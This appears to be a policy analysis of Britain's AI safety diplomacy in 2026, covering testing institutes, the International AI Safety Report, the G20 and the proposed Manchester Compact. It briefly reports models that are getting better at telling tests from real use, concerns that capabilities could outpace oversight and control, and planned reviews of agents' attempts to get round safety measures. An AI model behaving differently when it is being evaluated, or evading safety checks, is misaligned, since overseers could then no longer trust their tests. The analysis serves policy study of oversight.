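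The government had apparently not published a reply to *Guardrails for Growth* by early December. Burnham's statement of 30 November addressed some of the same issues, including openness about incidents and independent checks on developers, but he presented these as aims for an international agreement. The committee had anticipated that answer and warned that negotiations abroad must not delay safeguards at home. Mondaq did not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. Unless ministers introduced a bill earlier, the committee's recommendations would be unlikely to take effect before 2028, even if the government accepted them all.

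## Keeping Britain's role as international convenor

The Bletchley summit made Britain a convenor of governments and scientists, a role that did not depend on having the biggest AI companies. Labour continued the scientific and technical side of this work, but for two years it provided little political leadership. In September 2026, Burnham began trying to recover that leadership through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies.

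### The network of testing institutes

The Biden administration launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States was the network's first chair and Britain a senior member, although Britain's institute had largely inspired the network.

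Testers from Britain, the United States and Singapore had already jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model made by Meta, on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters for diplomacy because, if two governments test the same model and only one finds it dangerous, they need to know whether they disagree about the model or set up their software differently. In 2025 members ran another exercise to improve tests of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. They did not try to rank the models.

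In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, treated those two changes as part of a wider turn towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. The network's new name accurately describes its work, and it may have made membership easier for the Trump administration to accept.

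Britain also made agreements with individual countries. Shamir and Khullar mention a partnership between the British and Canadian institutes in June 2025. The AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart on 25 May 2026. On 30 June, it announced a joint statement with Germany on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Germany had previously taken part in the network only through the European Union.

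Coordinating the network gives Britain influence over how other governments measure AI models, but not over whether companies give them access. Most members have no frontier AI company of their own, so they depend on voluntary access even more than Britain does.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British government pays for the International AI Safety Report and its secretariat, which is part of the AI Security Institute. Yoshua Bengio still leads the report. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD.

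The International AI Safety Report divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless, while one that waits for proof may find that the harm has already happened. Sunak had relied on the first of these risks when he said it was too soon to write laws.

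A year between editions was too long, so two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026. It reported that some models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. It also noted that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

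By February 2026 the United States, which has the most frontier AI companies, had stopped endorsing the report and declined to back that year's edition. China remained on the panel. The report can be accurate without American approval, and it draws on plenty of American research, but Sunak had wanted a document that governments would accept as a common starting point.

### The summits after Paris

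The political meetings moved further from the Bletchley agenda than the scientific work did. Shamir and Khullar found that the G7 summit in Canada in June 2025 included almost no discussion of governing the most advanced models. The leaders' statement on AI concentrated on growth, prosperity and competitiveness, and its main projects aimed to get governments and small businesses to use AI.

India hosted the next meeting in the Bletchley series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The agenda focused mainly on access to AI, economic development, skills and public services. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Narayan represented Britain and promoted the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, whose new partners included OpenAI and Microsoft.

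Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The United States and China also signed. The declaration included a section on secure and trusted AI, but it was voluntary and set no test or threshold for frontier models. If ministers had refused the Paris text only because it was too weak on security, they should have hesitated over this one as well. The more obvious difference is that the United States was willing to sign in New Delhi but not in Paris.

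Switzerland is due to host the following summit in Geneva in 2027, so the series that Sunak started will continue, with more participants and less attention to catastrophic risk. Burnham chose to make his own proposal at the G20, where Britain will set the agenda.

### Burnham's pitch at the United Nations

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office. That changed in September, when researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI could kill everybody and the press reported that the company had withheld Mythos 5.1. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD proposing a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that he wanted "a safety first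 approach" rather than a ban on innovation.

Burnham asked for something looser at the UN General Assembly in New York later that month. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and to seek one set of global principles and standards. klaipeda.diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* quotes him as saying that these should give countries the transparency and access they need to prepare for AI's effects. He also announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to defend critical infrastructure.

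He presented Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between other nations and told reporters he was looking for a "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and making it safe. Business Standard reported that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Trump had also posted that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By the end of the week, the press had reported that the White House had asked for American officials to test new models before the British did.

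Burnham started poorly as a neutral mediator, because he was asking for access to be written into global principles while the US government, which controlled most of that access, was making Britain wait for it. But he secured a practical agreement with the US on infrastructure in the same week, which suggests that Washington objected more to common rules than to cooperation with Britain.

### The letter of 29 November

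Burnham returned to the subject two months later with support from the AI Security Institute. On 30 November he read to the Liaison Committee from a letter De Zoete and Burnikell had dated the day before. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. How far it would go was "highly uncertain". In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model designs a more capable successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same.

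The directors' main conclusion was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they remained highly uncertain about this. They were firmer about safety research, saying that current techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

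The Straits Times attributes to the letter the much-repeated statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but the phrase is probably Burnham's. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, those are his own words between two quotations. The distinction matters because the prime minister was slightly more definite than his advisers.

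Inc. Russia's summary of the letter describes how even partial automation of AI research could be dangerous. Models produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, so companies give some of the checking to other models. Any error those models miss may affect the next generation, which will do still more of the work. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments could learn about the problem late. Signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

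The institute based its assessment on three years of its own research, along with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Inc. Russia reports these figures from the companies:

| Figure in the letter | Earlier figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic's model, did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026 | Under 1% in February | People still supervised the work |
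| AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work | None given | A substantial part can still leave the hard decisions to people |
| An average OpenAI researcher directed nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work every day | About half a day at the start of 2026 | It counts the amount of work and not its value |
| OpenAI's use of agents in September would have cost about twice its researchers' pay | None given | It uses the prices charged to customers and leaves out the researchers' shares |

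OpenAI's figure rose roughly twelvefold in less than a year, and Anthropic's rose at least as steeply. But all four figures come from the companies, as the institute acknowledged. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its numbers as a way to let the public see inside the industry. That is useful, but a company that wants others to slow down with it also has a reason to publicise rapid change. Neither company reported a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

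OpenAI's later figures show the same mix of speed and limits. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and passed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on running models efficiently. The company told Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that people were still central to AI development. Agents that can monitor experiments but cannot reliably write the core software speed up research without replacing researchers.

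The institute also listed things that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data. Models still struggle to interpret ambiguous results, which is a large part of research. So the letter is decent evidence that companies are automating their work quickly, but much weaker evidence that a runaway process is near. Its claim about safety techniques holds even if progress slows, because no known method fully guarantees that a model will behave as its developers intend (HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* makes the same point from the letter).

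The day after Burnham spoke, the institute published a result that did not rely on the companies' figures. It had spent five months building its hardest cyber test, a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed it, and the newer model needed just over five hours. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so a real company might have fared better. But the models carried out original security research, which the institute had not seen before, and the institute thought they were probably more capable than it had measured.

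That result is awkward for the letter, because an institute whose hardest test lasts less than a day will struggle to tell governments how much more dangerous the next model is.

### Four guardrails, compared with Bletchley

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a Manchester Compact on AI safety during Britain's presidency. 10 Downing Street sums it up as the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The compact has no public text yet, only four guardrails that Burnham described as the start of a conversation.

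| Guardrail | Nearest part of the Bletchley Declaration | What Burnham added |
|---|---|---|
| Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene | Concern about unintended loss of control | Control as a requirement at every level of development |
| Transparency: developers tell governments and the public about risks | Encouragement to developers to be open about how they measure and reduce risks | Rapid reporting of incidents |
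| Independent verification: outside experts check how developers manage risks | Developers' responsibility for safety, including through testing; countries to build their own ways to evaluate models | Experts who may work inside the companies |
| AI for good: the public benefits, and bad actors do not get dangerous models | AI should be safe, human-centred and used for good | An explicit aim of keeping powerful models away from bad actors |

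The fourth guardrail is the least new, at least in its first half. The second and third clearly go further than Bletchley, because incident reports and outside inspectors would produce information that companies do not select themselves. Burnham's concern with AI building AI also shifts attention to what happens before release. In 2023 governments mostly discussed testing models that companies were about to sell, but a model that helps design its successor can matter before any customer sees it.

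Governments also have incident reports and three years of tests that they lacked at Bletchley, and Burnham is asking what companies should have to do as a result.

The guardrails omit some measures that the companies themselves had promised or proposed. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they do not specify when a company must stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing AI development in November, and his principles for legislation included measures to manage that pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham could add a similar provision, but it would be much harder to get Washington to accept than a duty to report incidents.

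An assessment of Anthropic that autumn gave some idea of how hard independent verification will be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access and left it free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. But the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

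That is a serious reason, because publishing a better way to automate AI research might start the race that the compact is supposed to restrain. But withholding the evidence leaves the public to trust METR's judgement, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A compact could help by letting a few government institutes see the unredacted evidence and compare their conclusions without publishing it. Anthropic already plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk staff.

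Byrne asked Burnham about the redactions and whether the companies would accept his principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. A company that agrees could still object to specific inspections.

### The timetable

Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and his plan has earlier steps.

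| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | King Charles due to host a session on AI principles at the palace |
| Before the Miami summit | AI Security Institute to publish proposed international standards for discussion |
| 14 and 15 December 2026 | G20 leaders meet in Miami and the United States hands the presidency to Britain |
| During 2027 | Britain chairs the G20 and negotiates the compact |
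| 27 and 28 November 2027 | Leaders meet in Manchester, where Burnham hopes to secure agreement |

The institute had about two weeks from Burnham's announcement to meet the first deadline. According to Inc. Russia, the drafts will cover monitoring of frontier models, transparency about automated research and risk management. They will be voluntary.

A year is little time to negotiate an international agreement, and AI can change a great deal in that time. In February, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If that rate held, the tasks would be more than five times as long by the time leaders met in Manchester, and the institute thought the newest models were improving even faster. Specific limits agreed in early 2027 could be out of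 date before anyone signed them. The compact may therefore need to settle who will update the standards, as well as the initial standards themselves.

### A G20 text, a coalition or technical standards

A G20 agreement would have the widest political reach, because the group includes the United States, China, India and the European Union. The G20 has been more cooperative on AI than its members' relations might suggest. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, which found none that framed AI governance in terms of competition, a race or rivalry. The group adopted AI principles in 2019, and later presidencies built on them.

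Those principles are not binding, though, and governments agree more easily to wording that doesn't require them to change anything. The G20 works by consensus, so one government can remove any sentence it dislikes. The United States also used its own presidency to take the subject in another direction. In September 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a text with a similar name, *The AI Prosperity Compact*. It is a pledge of voluntary spending on training and good jobs, with a blank space for the signatory's name. It does not mention severe risks, testing or incidents. Britain would be asking the same group to move from that to outside inspectors within 14 months.

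A smaller coalition could go further because it would not have to soften the text for the United States or China. Canada, Australia, Germany and Japan already work with the British institute, and the Canadian government and the European Commission had suffered AI-assisted attacks shortly before Burnham spoke. Such countries might agree to make incident reporting compulsory, share what they learned and buy AI only from companies that accepted outside checks.

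*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, pointed out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A coalition would have to use its members' markets as leverage, because most of the companies would be outside it. If Britain made demands alone, it might lose access to a product, but abandoning Britain, the European Union, Japan and Canada together would cost a company much more. The committee supported an international convention on AI safety and opened a call for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027.

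Technical standards need the least diplomacy because the institute can draft them, its partners can test them, and companies can adopt them without a treaty. The network's early exercises showed why common methods are useful, and Britain coordinates the group best placed to write them.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has proposed a standards body led by the United States that would compete with Britain's role as convenor. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the reviews might later become compulsory. The reviews would cover cyber security, biological threats and agents' attempts to get round safety measures. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reported that he saw the body as a possible starting point for international consensus. His plan has the advantage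 of starting with the country that can influence most developers. British testers could contribute, but Britain would then be advising on the standards instead of convening the countries that set them.

Standards look like the most achievable of the three routes, but ministers would need to go beyond voluntary standards, which have the same weakness as voluntary access. A coalition could later make the standards harder to ignore by writing them into procurement rules or law, and a general G20 text would make it easier for other countries to join. Starting with the G20 text would let the most reluctant member set the pace.

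### What helps Burnham and what stands in his way

Britain's best asset is an institute that other governments respect. It has much more money than its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which gives governments without their own testers a practical reason to listen to him. He also credited Sunak with founding the institute, which is more likely to survive the next election if both main parties can take credit for it.

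The dangers are easier to explain than they were in 2023. Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from organisations getting better at recognising such attacks, or being more willing to report them. Even so, ministers in Canberra, Ottawa and Brussels now have real examples of attacks. Companies want a forum as well. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, thought Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines.

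Britain's dependence on American companies is the most immediate obstacle. Narayan acknowledged in October that anybody "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long an arrangement would last. The institute's reputation rests partly on testing models before release, and the US government has shown that it can interrupt those tests. British negotiators may therefore jeopardise the access that gives Britain influence if they push too hard for outside inspectors. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, thought Britain could gain leverage by building many more data centres and working with open models. That might eventually reduce its dependence, but is unlikely to do so by November 2027.

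Trump could block a strong G20 text on his own. He sees AI as a race against China, and an agreement that bound American companies while Chinese ones evaded it would confirm his suspicions. An agreement that excluded China would worry him for the same reason. Burnham has to persuade Washington that restraint will be mutual before he has any evidence that Beijing will accept it.

China has been more willing than the United States to sign general statements, including those at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Its response to inspectors is harder to predict. Chinese companies have released many powerful open models, and Burnham's fourth guardrail calls for keeping such models in the hands of "good actors". If Chinese officials see this as a Western attempt to restrict a Chinese strength, they may refuse the guardrail or demand wording that means very little. They have objected to G20 texts before.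 In September 2026 China accepted only part of a finance ministers' statement, although members agreed a separate one that promised cooperation on AI, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

Burnham could also remove one obstacle without other countries' agreement. He wants governments to make developers report incidents quickly and accept independent checks, but British law did not require either when he announced the guardrails. An Indian or Brazilian minister could reasonably ask why Britain had not imposed these requirements itself first.
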